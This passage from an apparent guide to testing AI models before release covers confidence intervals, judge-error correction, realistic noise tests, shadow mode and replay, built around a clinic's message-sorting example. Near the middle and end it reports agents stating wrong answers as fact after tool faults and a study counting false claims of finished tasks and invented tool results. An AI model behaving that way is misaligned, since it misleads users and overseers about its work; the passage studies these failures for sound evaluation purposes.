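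Bowyer and colleagues found that the paired formula, like the usual formula for a single rate, gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests. They provide a Bayesian alternative with code.

### Related test items

All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent. Test sets often break this assumption because writing ten versions of one question is easier than writing ten new questions. If a model fails one version, it will probably fail the others, so the extra versions add little information.

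Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates used to generate school maths problems affects the variation in one small maths model's score. For sets of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score between test sets was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten. Confidence intervals that ignored the templates stayed about the same width, so with ten templates the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time.

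The correction is to work out how many independent cases the test is really worth:

**effective cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

Here m is the number of items from each source, and ρ (rho) measures how alike their results are. It is 0 if items from one source are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always give the same result. Qiu's estimate for the maths templates was 0.74. If the clinic's 1,000 messages were ten rewordings each of 100 real messages, with the same ρ, they would give only as much information as about 130 independent messages. The interval for 40 misses would widen from 3.0–5.4% to 1.8–8.9%, and the pass would become undecided. For coding tasks taken from the same software project, Qiu's estimate of ρ was only about 0.04. The clinic's candidate would still pass with that value, so a team has to estimate ρ for its own kind of data.

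Miller's remedy is to estimate the effect from the test results themselves, using clustered standard errors. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this made the standard error three times as large. This method works poorly when there are few sources. Qiu tried a similar method that resamples whole sources, and its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and never when all the coding tasks came from one project. Qiu got much better results by estimating ρ from earlier tests on other questions or models. The clinic's simplest protection is to collect messages from many patients and count the patients as well as the messages.

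### Repeated runs

An AI model can answer the same input differently each time, so a team may run the same test several times. Repeating a test of 100 messages ten times gives 1,000 results but still covers only 100 messages. If the candidate misses the same four messages every time, it has 40 misses in 1,000 results. Treating those results as 1,000 separate messages would wrongly put the miss rate between 3.0% and 5.4%, and the candidate would pass. The calculation should use four misses in 100 messages, which leaves the result undecided.

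The correction is to average the runs for each message first, so that a message missed in three runs of ten counts as 0.3 of a miss, and then calculate the standard error across messages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the uncertainty due to the model's randomness from the uncertainty due to the choice of questions. More runs reduce only the first. In an example of Miller's, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to get steadier scores, because that changes the model's behaviour. The clinic should test the candidate at the settings it will use on patients' messages.

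### Many groups at once

Checking more groups makes at least one false result more likely. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, calculates that 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false result, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of checks. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls it "conservative but trivial to apply".

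A release gate doesn't need the correction if every group must pass. If one group's true miss rate is over the limit, the candidate can be released by mistake only if that group passes, which happens at most about 2.5% of the time, however many other groups there are. Zhang and colleagues prove this for release decisions, and *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) states the same principle for statistical tests in general.

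A good candidate can fail a gate that requires it to pass on every group. If it has a 97% chance of passing each of 20 independent groups, it has only a 54% chance of passing them all. Zhang and colleagues tried their gate on models that recognise handwritten digits, with only 35 to 37 test images of each digit. Every candidate failed, although the candidates were on average slightly more accurate than the incumbent.

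The correction is necessary when a team can act on some groups and ignore others. The clinic's criteria allow this, since a candidate that fails on noisy messages might still handle clean ones. Each group then adds a chance of making a mistake. With two groups, the clinic should use 97.5% intervals instead of 95% ones. For 40 misses in 1,000, the wider interval is 2.8% to 5.6%, which is still a pass.

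Choosing among many candidates on the same test causes a larger problem. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful to release. A gate that accepted any candidate with a passing result released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A team can also choose its best candidate on one set of data and test only that one on another. Resubmitting revised versions to the same test causes the same problem.

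The Bonferroni correction makes harm harder to detect, so it makes a gate more dangerous if the gate releases candidates unless it detects harm. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, such a gate released a slightly harmful candidate 93% of the time with one group and 99.7% of the time with 32.

### Errors by an automated judge

The clinic can count missed messages without a judge by comparing the candidate's chosen queue with the correct one. Free text is harder to grade. Suppose the candidate also writes a one-line summary of each urgent message, and the clinic decides that at most 8% of summaries may leave out the urgent symptom. A second AI model judges 1,000 summaries and flags 60. The Wilson interval is 4.7% to 7.6%, so the candidate appears to pass because the whole interval is below 8%.

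But the judge makes mistakes too. People check its work on 100 summaries that do leave out the symptom and 100 that don't. The judge flags 60 of the faulty summaries and one of the good ones, so its catch rate is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that dates from 1978. In terms of failures, it is:

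**true failure rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)**

For the clinic, the corrected rate is (6% − 1%) ÷ (60% − 1%), or about 8.5%, which is over the limit. The interval must also allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which were estimated from only 200 summaries. With Lee and colleagues' formula, it runs from about 2% to 12%, so the apparent pass is undecided. In their simulations, corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while uncorrected ones almost never did.

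The clinic might do better to have people grade summaries directly. If they graded 200 chosen at random and found 17 faulty, the interval would be 5.4% to 13.2%. The result would still be undecided, but the interval would be narrower than the corrected one, and nobody would have to find 100 faulty summaries first.

Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge is most useful when about half the answers are wrong, which is unlikely for a model close to release. At a failure rate of 8%, a judge that is equally reliable on good and bad answers would have to be right about 94% of the time to beat the same number of human grades. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers, was accurate enough to beat human grading. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

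The correction still works if failures are more common in the test than in the summaries that people checked. It stops working if the judge's error rates differ between the two sets, for example because the judge misses more omissions when the original message is full of typos. The clinic would therefore need to measure those rates separately for clean and noisy messages, and for each model if the two models write in different styles.

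## Testing under realistic noise

The clinic set a separate limit for noisy messages, so it needs test messages with the same flaws as patients' real messages. For systems that use tools, realistic noise also includes tool failures. Deliberate attacks need a different kind of test, because an attacker searches for the input that does the most damage, while most patients make mistakes because they are typing quickly on a phone.

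### Building a noise test

The team starts by collecting real imperfect inputs. The clinic can take them from its own records, including messages that staff had to correct or retype, which are often the worst. According to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers rarely test on natural misspellings because these are hard to collect. But natural errors have patterns that random ones lack, such as common abbreviations and mistakes that the same person keeps making.

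Bug reports are a good source of realistic noise for testing AI agents, which work by calling tools such as databases and web services. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ties each of its 22 kinds of disturbance to a bug report or a published study. Other researchers run agents on live servers, which produce real failures without anyone having to inject them, as *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes.

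Next, the team counts the flaws by type. Suppose the clinic's staff read a random sample of 1,000 messages and find 200 noisy ones. In 110 the main problem is typing or dictation errors, in 50 a bad scan or photo, and in 40 a missing field. The noisy share is 20%, with a 95% interval of 17.6% to 22.6%. The clinic should also count urgent messages separately, because someone in pain may type worse than someone renewing a prescription.

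How often noise occurs in real use matters because many published tests add it to every item. In one test condition, Zhou and colleagues made the first tool call fail in every run, and accuracy fell by roughly 30%. If tools failed in only 2% of a team's real tasks, the same weakness would lower its overall accuracy by about 0.6%. This estimate depends on the failure rate per task, which can be much higher than the rate per call when a task takes several calls. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejected individual tool calls at random, and a 10% rejection rate noticeably lowered performance. At that rate, an agent that makes seven calls has a 52% chance of at least one failure.

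The team can measure how often the candidate fails on real noisy messages, but can't always tell whether the noise caused the failures, because patients who send blurred scans may also have more complicated problems. To separate the two causes, the team adds flaws of a known strength to clean messages, such as errors in 5% or 10% of the words. Image researchers have used this method since at least 2019, when ImageNet-C applied graded noise, blur and weather effects to photographs.

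How bad an image looks is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine models that answer questions about pictures. Severe darkening lowered their accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while a mild blur, like a view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points. The team should therefore test several kinds and strengths of damage and measure the effect of each.

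Noise can also change the correct answer, so a candidate may fail because the test is faulty. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that one wrong character from a speech recogniser can change a question's meaning. At the clinic, a lost zero could turn a dangerous dose into a normal one. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) left all numbers untouched when they added typing errors, so that the answers stayed valid. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) built tool failures into 1,250 tasks and checked automatically whether an agent could still reach the right answer. The check failed for 108 tasks, which reviewers had to repair, replace or remove.

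The clinic can ask a nurse to sort each altered message without seeing the original. If the nurse's answer differs from the original label, the clinic relabels the message or drops it from the test. It should keep real messages that nobody can read, because patients will go on sending them. A candidate should pass these to a person, and it fails if it files one as routine.

The team must also check that the noise reached the model. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports that in 84 of 307 runs meant to make tools return incomplete data, the fault changed nothing, for example because the output was only one row long. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent chooses what to look up, so after the same fault it may see the information that would expose the error in one run and miss it in the next. An average over all runs is therefore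 weak evidence about whether the agent ignores warnings it has seen.

Finally, the team runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same noisy items and compares their results item by item, as it did with the clean ones. It should also run the clean items twice as a control. When Hu and colleagues did this, 7.5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong with no noise added.

### Why invented noise can mislead

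Artificial noise is easier to produce than real noise, but it can make a test too easy or too hard. Artificial speech often makes it too easy. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that Whisper, a speech recogniser, had an error rate of 3.7% on artificial children's speech and 21.7% on recordings of real children.

Random typos tend to be too harsh a test. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), models cope better with typos that follow the keyboard layout than with random ones, and people find the keyboard typos more natural. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took its kinds of noise from real logs of people using agents, but then tuned the noise to do as much damage as possible to a strong model while leaving each task solvable. Its results therefore probably overstate how much performance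 drops in ordinary use.

*Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) found that artificial recordings can understate or overstate a speech recogniser's error rate. The researchers made artificial copies of 507 Turkish recordings and ran both versions through six recognisers. With a standard artificial voice, the average error rate was 5.7 points lower than on the real recordings. They then tried to make the copies more realistic by cloning each speaker's voice and matching the background noise and the speaker's pace. The error rate rose to 13.5 points higher than on the real recordings, possibly because the software distorted the speech when it changed the pace.

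All 507 copies in the standard voice were together about as useful for estimating the true error rate as nine real recordings. A clinic with 50 real noisy messages may therefore be able to estimate its error rate more accurately than a clinic with thousands of invented messages.

How well artificial noise stands in for real noise also depends on its kind. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied models that label the objects in street scenes. They measured the correlation between the models' scores in artificial and real bad weather, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but 0.35 for fog. Between scores under artificial brightness changes and scores at night, it was 0.27.

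The clinic can use the incumbent to check its invented noise. If the incumbent misses 7% of real noisy messages and 15% of invented ones, the invented noise is too harsh. Even if the rates match, the invented noise may make the wrong messages difficult. When Tuncer and colleagues added standard background noise to one artificial voice, the error rate came close to the rate on real speech, but the artificial copies became worse at predicting which sentences were hard. The clinic should therefore base its decision on real noisy messages, and use invented ones to find causes of errors and to cover flaws that are too rare to collect.

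### Typing, dictation and tone

Hu and colleagues tested five small open models on questions in maths, programming, science and general knowledge. They altered each question to imitate typing or dictation and compared accuracy with that on the originals. Typing errors lowered accuracy by an average of 3.0% of its original level, and the dictated versions lowered it by 9.7%. Among the dictated versions, accuracy fell most when software shortened what the person said, as some dictation tools do. The drop was 24.1% overall and 14.9% on the questions that kept their meaning.

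Typing errors made little difference until about 12% of the words contained one, and then accuracy fell quickly. Errors did more damage when several fell in the same word. Three errors in each of 20% of the words were about twice as harmful as one error in each of 50%. For comparison, *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024) cites an estimated spelling error rate of up to 7% in health records and patient notes.

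Stronger models probably lose less to noise. Letting one model reason at length before answering removed most of the loss from typing errors but barely changed the loss from dictation. The dictated questions were text that another model had rewritten to sound spoken, so the study leaves out most of the word errors that real speech recognition would introduce.

A patient's tone can also affect a model's decision. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to decide from descriptions of patients whether each one could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original descriptions, compared with 90.5% for physicians. When the researchers made the language more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points. MedGemma, the least accurate model on the originals,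 never lost more than 3.6 points.

Some of the rewriting might have changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the cases where the physicians' majority answer had stayed the same. Across four kinds of rewriting, GPT-4o's score fell by an average of 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, while the physicians' score rose by 0.8. These are older models, and another model wrote the altered descriptions, so the design is more useful to the clinic than the exact numbers.

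The altered descriptions often made the models recommend more unnecessary care. At the clinic, that would mean false alarms, which waste seconds, rather than missed urgent messages. A noise test should therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately.

### Degraded images

A model that is best on clean documents can be much worse than its rivals on photographs. For *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scanned or photographed each of the 1,355 pages in a standard test for document-reading software under five conditions, including crumpled paper, poor light and a tilted camera. The words on the pages didn't change, so the original answer key still applied. The researchers retook any photograph that came out unreadable.

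PaddleOCR-VL, a small specialised model, scored 92.1 out of 100 on scans, and Gemini 3 Pro, a large general one, scored 89.5. On tilted photographs the specialised model fell to 77.5, while Gemini stayed at 89.5. Their average scores on a mix of the two would be equal if about 18% of the pages were tilted photographs. A team that receives only scans should therefore prefer the specialised model, but Gemini is the better choice if customers photograph pages with their phones.

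Specialised models can overcome this weakness. A newer version of PaddleOCR-VL scored above 92 in all five conditions, though Baidu made both the model and the test. *DocPTBench* (2025) found a similar reversal, in which general models overtook many specialised ones on photographs. One specialised model's error score rose from 14.6 to 46.4.

### Faulty tool results

A fault that looks like a normal result is more dangerous for an agent than an error message. Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents 30 tasks that involved files, databases and web requests, and made the tools fail in nine ways. Across 2,100 runs, the agents answered correctly 19% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26% of runs.

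When a tool returned only part of the data, the agents gave a wrong answer in 38% of runs. For example, an agent might add up half the rows of a table and report total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When a tool denied access, the agents reported a failure or gave no answer in 78% of runs and gave a wrong answer in 15%.

Tian and colleagues also found that agents often fail to recognise faults, but can usually work around a fault once they know about it. They ran five models on 200 tasks, once with working tools and once with faulty ones, and accuracy was 35 to 50 points lower with the faulty tools. Telling agents that had failed what was wrong with the tool recovered 60–80% of the lost accuracy. Giving them ten more rounds of work without that explanation helped much less.

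Tool faults can change which agent is best, too. On one set of tasks in Wang, Chen and colleagues' study, Qwen3-Max scored 87% and GPT-5.2 81% with clean input. Qwen3-Max fell to 56% and GPT-5.2 to 61% with noisy tools.

### The clinic's noisy messages

The clinic tests its candidate on 1,000 clean urgent messages and 300 real noisy ones, which take about 15 days to collect. The candidate misses 40 of the clean messages (4%) and 30 of the noisy ones (10%). The incumbent misses 60 and 21 of the same messages, which matches its record of 6% and 7%. With the usual mix of clean and noisy messages, the candidate's overall miss rate is:

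**0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.2%**

The incumbent's miss rate is 6.2%, so the candidate would miss one fewer urgent message a day. But the interval for the candidate's miss rate in the noisy group runs from about 7.1% to 13.9%. That includes the 8% limit, so the noisy group is undecided under the three-way rule, and the candidate may be breaking the limit there.

The paired comparison is more worrying. Suppose both models miss 16 of the same noisy messages, so the candidate alone misses 14 and the incumbent alone misses five. The candidate's miss rate is then three points higher, with an interval of 0.2 to 5.8 points. The candidate is probably worse than the incumbent on noisy messages, but the test is too small to show whether the difference exceeds the one-point margin.

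The candidate's overall advantage also depends on how many messages are noisy. If s is the noisy share of urgent messages, the two models have the same overall miss rate when:

**4(1 − s) + 10s = 6(1 − s) + 7s**

**4 + 6s = 6 + s**

**s = 2 ÷ 5 = 40%**

| Noisy share of urgent messages | Candidate misses | Incumbent misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| 20% (now) | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| 30% | 5.8% | 6.3% |
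| 40% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 7.6% | 6.6% |

The incumbent is better than the candidate when more than 40% of urgent messages are noisy. But the candidate's overall miss rate doesn't reach the 8% limit until two-thirds of urgent messages are noisy, so a clinic that checked only that limit would not notice that the incumbent had become the better system.

The same calculation works for any two models if one is better on clean cases and the other on noisy ones:

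**break-even share = clean advantage ÷ (clean advantage + noisy disadvantage)**

At the clinic, the break-even share is 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40%. But the noisy disadvantage could be anywhere from 0.2 to 5.8 points, so even if the clean advantage is exactly two points, the true break-even share could be anywhere from about 26% to over 90%. The lower figure is not far above the current share of 20%.

### The objection that every model degrades

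Every model that Wang, Chen and colleagues tried on one set of customer-service tasks did worse with noise. When Hu and colleagues put errors into every word of a maths test, accuracy fell by as much as 40 points. Someone who wants to release the candidate could therefore object that enough noise would make any model fail the test.

The objection fails because the clinic took its noisy messages from its own records and knows how common they are, so it could not choose any amount of noise it liked. It also gave the same messages to the incumbent, which missed 7% of them, only one percentage point more than its rate on clean messages. Software can therefore manage this noise, but the candidate handles it badly, with a miss rate six points higher than on clean messages.

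The clinic should judge candidates by their miss rates at its real level of noise, not by how much noise raises those rates. For example, another candidate might miss 1% of clean messages and 6% of noisy ones. Its miss rate would rise by five points, but it would still beat the incumbent in both groups. Tests with stronger noise can show how much worse the messages could get before a model fails, but they shouldn't be part of the pass mark.

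The objection is stronger when the incumbent also exceeds the limit. If the incumbent missed 12% of noisy messages, rejecting a candidate that missed 10% would leave patients worse off. The clinic would then need to reconsider its limit or have staff read the noisy messages.

### From the noise result to a decision

When a candidate does well on clean cases and worse on noisy ones, the best option depends mainly on whether software can recognise the noisy cases before the candidate decides them.

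| Situation | Option to consider |
|---|---|
| Software can recognise the noisy cases | A fallback control that sends them to a person or the incumbent |
| The frequency of the noise, or its effect, is uncertain | Shadow mode |
| Failures are severe and software cannot recognise the cases | Rejection |
| The model is live and the noisy share is rising | Restriction if software can recognise the cases, rollback if it cannot |

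A simple rule can find an empty field, a low-resolution scan or an "access denied" message. A missing second page is harder to spot, and so is a dictation error that produces another real word. A rule that recognises most noisy messages could still let through the ones that the candidate gets wrong, so the clinic should test its rule on the 30 noisy messages that the candidate missed and count how many it catches.

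For now, the clinic's main problem is uncertainty. If the candidate's true miss rate on noisy messages is 10%, the clinic needs about 1,500 noisy urgent messages for an 80% chance of a clear fail. Collecting them would take 11 weeks at 20 a day. In shadow mode, the clinic could do this without exposing patients to the candidate's mistakes and also check whether the noisy share is really 20%. If the clinic finds a reliable way to recognise noisy messages, it can start planning a fallback control sooner, because the candidate is already clearly within the limit on clean messages.

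A worse result would justify rejection. Suppose the candidate had missed 60 of the 300 noisy messages, mostly because it treated scans with the lower half missing as complete. The interval would be 15.9% to 24.9%, clearly over the limit. The clinic's criteria would not let the candidate decide noisy messages, but the clinic couldn't keep those messages away from it without a way to recognise them, and more data would not solve that problem.

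After release, the noisy share can rise without any change to the model. Suppose the clinic releases the candidate and then launches an app that lets patients photograph their letters. Staff check 200 random urgent messages and find that 70 (35%) are noisy. The interval is 29% to 42%, so the share may already have passed the 40% break-even point. The clinic should send photographed messages back to the incumbent or, if it can't separate them, roll back the candidate. It doesn't need to prove that the share is above 40% first, because patients with noisy messages are already likely to be worse off than under the incumbent.

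## Running a candidate in shadow mode

The clinic's candidate missed 10% of noisy urgent messages offline, but the test was too small to show whether the candidate's true miss rate exceeds the 8% limit. In shadow mode the clinic can collect more cases without risk to patients, because the incumbent still decides where each message goes. Hospitals often call a shadow run a silent trial.

### Before the run starts

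A candidate doesn't have to meet every limit before it enters shadow mode, since the run is often meant to find out whether it does. But it should have finished the offline test without a critical failure, and it shouldn't be clearly over the limit in every group. Otherwise nurses would spend weeks labelling messages for a candidate that the clinic will reject.

The team then blocks side effects, so that the candidate can only read messages and write to its own log. Sorting software may also send automatic replies or add flags to patients' records, and a candidate that did either would be acting on real cases before anyone had approved it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) sets the same condition for hospitals, that outputs at this stage must not enter the medical record or influence clinical decisions. The clinic can check the block by sending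 itself a few invented urgent messages and confirming that only the log changes.

The clinic also needs to check privacy, because shadow mode gives patients' messages to a second system. It should confirm that the candidate's supplier may lawfully receive them, limit who can read the log, and set a date for deleting it. According to the orthopaedic guide, such studies in the United States usually qualify for a faster ethics review, but the review board must still decide whether the software counts as a medical device. The guide also requires checks for bias between patient groups, and stress tests on unusual inputs before the next stage.

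The last check is that the extra load of running the candidate doesn't disrupt the incumbent. The candidate should work from a copy of each message, so that the incumbent keeps working normally if the candidate crashes or falls behind. The clinic can test this by switching the candidate off.

### Copying, recording and labelling

The candidate should receive the same inputs as the incumbent, at the same time and in the same form. If the clinic copied messages only after staff had retyped the bad scans, the run would not test the candidate on those scans. A team with too much traffic to copy in full can take a random sample, but a 10% sample takes ten times as long to collect the same number of cases.

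For each message, the log should record the time, the candidate's version and settings, both models' choices, the response time and any error. The shadow system that Qin and colleagues built for robots also stores a score for how far the two outputs diverge, which helps people find the cases worth reading. The clinic should compare the number of messages received with the number in the log. It should count a missing answer as a failure, because dropping those messages would make a candidate that timed out on long scans look better than it is.

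Labelling takes the most work. Somebody has to decide which messages were urgent, even where the two models agree, because both can be wrong. Nurses should label without seeing either model's choice, because a nurse who finds a message in the routine queue may be more likely to label it routine, which would make the incumbent look more accurate than it is. About 1,000 noisy messages arrive each day, and labelling them all at half a minute each takes about eight hours.

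### How long the run takes

The length of a run depends on how quickly cases arrive in the smallest group that matters. At the clinic, that group is noisy urgent messages, of which there are 20 a day. Suppose the clinic wants to know the candidate's miss rate to within two percentage points either side, and expects it to be about 10%:

**cases needed = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ half-width²**

**1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 864**

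**864 ÷ 20 a day ≈ 43 days**

The run takes 43 days if nurses label every noisy message and 86 days if they have time to label only half. Narrowing the interval to one point on either side would make the run four times as long.

Even a run of 864 messages may not show whether the candidate's miss rate exceeds the 8% limit. If the true rate is 10%, that run has only about a 58% chance of giving a result clearly over the limit, compared with 80% for a run of 1,500. The clinic chooses the shorter run because it would keep noisy messages away from the candidate whether the result was a fail or undecided, so an extra month would rarely change its decision.

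On the offline figures, even the shorter run means about 43 more missed messages than an immediate release.

Before the first message arrives, the clinic fixes the end date and the exit criteria:

| Result for the first 864 noisy urgent messages | What the clinic does |
|---|---|
| 53 misses or fewer | Moves to a limited release, if clean messages also pass and the candidate is within the margin in both groups |
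| 54 to 84 misses | Treats the noisy group as undecided, keeps those messages with the incumbent, and considers fallback controls |
| 85 misses or more | Does not let the candidate decide noisy messages, and rejects this version if software can't recognise them |
| Fewer than 864 labelled by day 50 | Holds, and fixes the labelling before it starts again |
| One confirmed critical failure, or any output that reaches a live queue | Stops the run |

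### A switch to active use under preregistered criteria

Teams usually want to release what they build, so they may end shadow mode too early, while nervous teams may never end it. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tried to avoid both problems by preregistering the exit criteria, or recording them before looking at the shadow data. The candidate was a detector for fluent but false text in the output of a working system of AI agents. One agent, for example, had turned a captured error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis". In shadow mode, the detector's warnings went into a separate part of a daily report, whereas in active use they would lower quality scores and alert a person.

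Wu required the detector to have no unfixed recurring false alarms, to have either caught at least one real failure or completed a period with no warnings, and to use almost no resources on quiet days.

On its first run, the detector wrongly flagged repeated star ratings in about ten sources. Wu fixed the fault the same day, and the detector then ran for 26 days without issuing a warning. That satisfied the second criterion, so Wu promoted the detector in July 2026, although it had not caught any real failures in live use.

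The choice is defensible because this detector does little harm if it stays silent, and Wu could return it to shadow mode by changing one setting. But the 26 days are weak evidence, because they are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 11% of days and don't show whether the detector would catch failures. In offline tests, it had caught all six examples of known failures but none of the four examples of new kinds.

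Active use didn't show how accurate the detector's warnings were, because it gave none over 12 recorded days. Wu therefore reported its precision, the share of warnings that are correct, as undefined. Reporting 100% because there had been no false alarms would have been wrong. By 5 October the detector had run for another 56 active days, still without a warning.

A quiet period would prove too little at the clinic, which is why its criteria require a number of labelled cases instead.

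Wu's preparations for the switch also exposed a fault in the switch and another in the evidence. The program that started the detector never loaded the setting for active use, so changing the setting would have had no effect. The detector's test suite had also been writing invented failures into the live records for about two months. A third fault appeared on the first day of active use. According to the reports, warnings now affected the scores, but the software added the warnings only after preparing the scoring request. A team should therefore send a known failure through the system after the switch and check that it has the intended effect.

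### What live inputs reveal

A model can do well offline and fail on live patients. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The model's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random infant with a blockage above a random infant without one. It was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than guessing, in the silent trial.

The researchers found that the live patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the format of the images had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two more sets of silent-trial data. The corrected model had to be tested on new data because the researchers had already used the first set to find out what was wrong.

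The robot study by Qin and colleagues, in which shadow mode supplied 40% of detections, shows which faults isolated tests can miss. The researchers planted faults in upgrades to a simulated arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. The isolated tests found every fault that weakened the robot's recovery from errors, and most of the stalls. But they missed every upgrade that retried its actions too often. Shadow mode found about eight of these in each repetition of the experiment.

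The 40% figure should be treated with caution because the whole study took place in PyBullet, a physics simulator, so even the "live" inputs were artificial. Qin and colleagues also estimate that without shadow mode, 6.2% of the upgrades put into use would have behaved unsafely, compared with none in the full system. They worked out the results for six of the eight versions in this comparison, including the one without shadow mode, from records of the full system rather than from separate runs. They say that repeat runs of two versions came within two points of the derived figures, but elsewhere in the paper they list independent runs of the same two versions as future work.

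Some of the study's tables are also inconsistent. In one, the checks caught 75% of faulty upgrades, with a false-accept rate of 0%. In another, they caught 100%, with false-accept rates of 54% to 64%. The paper defines this rate as the share of faulty upgrades that go live, but its discussion treats it as the share of good upgrades that the checks refused. If the discussion is right, the checks refused no good upgrades in the first experiment and more than half in the second.

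The rollback success rate is reported more consistently, at 79.6% in the results table and 79.8% in the abstract. It comes from five repetitions of 48 attempts each, made after the researchers disturbed the robot's sensors, movements or surroundings, and it varied little by type of disturbance. A real robot would probably do worse, because PyBullet can restore an earlier state instantly, while a real arm may be holding something. By another derived estimate, the success rate would fall to 58.3% if the team didn't check before activation that recovery would still work. The clinic can make that check during its shadow period, while the incumbent still handles every message.

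### What shadow mode cannot show

Nobody sees the candidate's output during a shadow run, so the run can't show how people would react to it. At the clinic, the log would record the candidate's false alarms but wouldn't show whether they would lead staff to skim the urgent queue. *AI as an intervention* similarly argues that a silent trial in medicine can measure an outcome related to patients' health, but that measuring the effect on patients takes other methods, such as a randomised trial.

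Researchers could use silent trials to study patients and staff more than they do now. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) examined how researchers run these trials. It covered 75 studies selected from 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025, according to a summary with the same title by the vendor OwnYourAI. Most of the studies measured technical performance, such as AUC. They often left out how staff would use the tool and whether patients and staff had any say in it. In the kidney study, by contrast, researchers also found that patients knew too little about how the model would affect their care, and they used that finding to design the display.

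Tikhomirov and colleagues found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare, and widely varying terms and reporting, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026). An international project called CANAIRI is now writing guidance. Its lead, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. In the project's founding paper, *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025), McCradden, London and colleagues argue for testing such tools where they will be used.

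Shadow mode also can't show what the candidate's own actions would lead to, because each new input follows from what the incumbent did. Suppose a customer asks a company's AI agent for a refund. The candidate would pay it, but the incumbent asks for a receipt. The customer replies to that request, and from then on the log shows only how the candidate would continue the incumbent's conversation. A system that sorts patients' messages has a smaller version of this problem. A patient who gets no reply may write again, so the incumbent's mistakes can produce messages that the candidate's might not.

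The third gap is the correct answer for cases that nobody labels. Labelling only the messages that the two models sort differently saves most of the work and still gives the difference between their numbers of misses, but it hides every urgent message that both models filed as routine. In the clinic's offline test, the candidate missed 30 of 300 noisy urgent messages, and the incumbent missed 16 of the same 30. A clinic that checked only disagreements would find 14 misses among 284 urgent messages, a rate of 4.9%, and might release a candidate whose miss rate in the full test was 10%.

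### Replaying past conversations

A shadow run is slow because the team has to wait for cases to arrive, while replay uses cases the team already has. If the clinic has kept 43 days of messages in their original form, the candidate could sort them in an afternoon, though nurses would still need about 360 hours to label the noisy ones. Replay can't test the live connection, and it misses anything that has changed since the messages came in.

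OpenAI tested replay on a large scale in a project called Deployment Simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers picked random points in recent ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after the user's message, and had the candidate write the next reply. An automated audit searched the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Another model then counted how often each of 20 known kinds occurred, from hateful content to false claims about having finished a task. The researchers used these counts to forecast the rates after release, and later checked the forecasts by running the same measurements on live traffic.

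The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four versions of GPT-5. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, so the forecasts may not hold for them.

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. Those results therefore couldn't have influenced either set of forecasts. The table shows four of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

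| Behaviour | Live rate, previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
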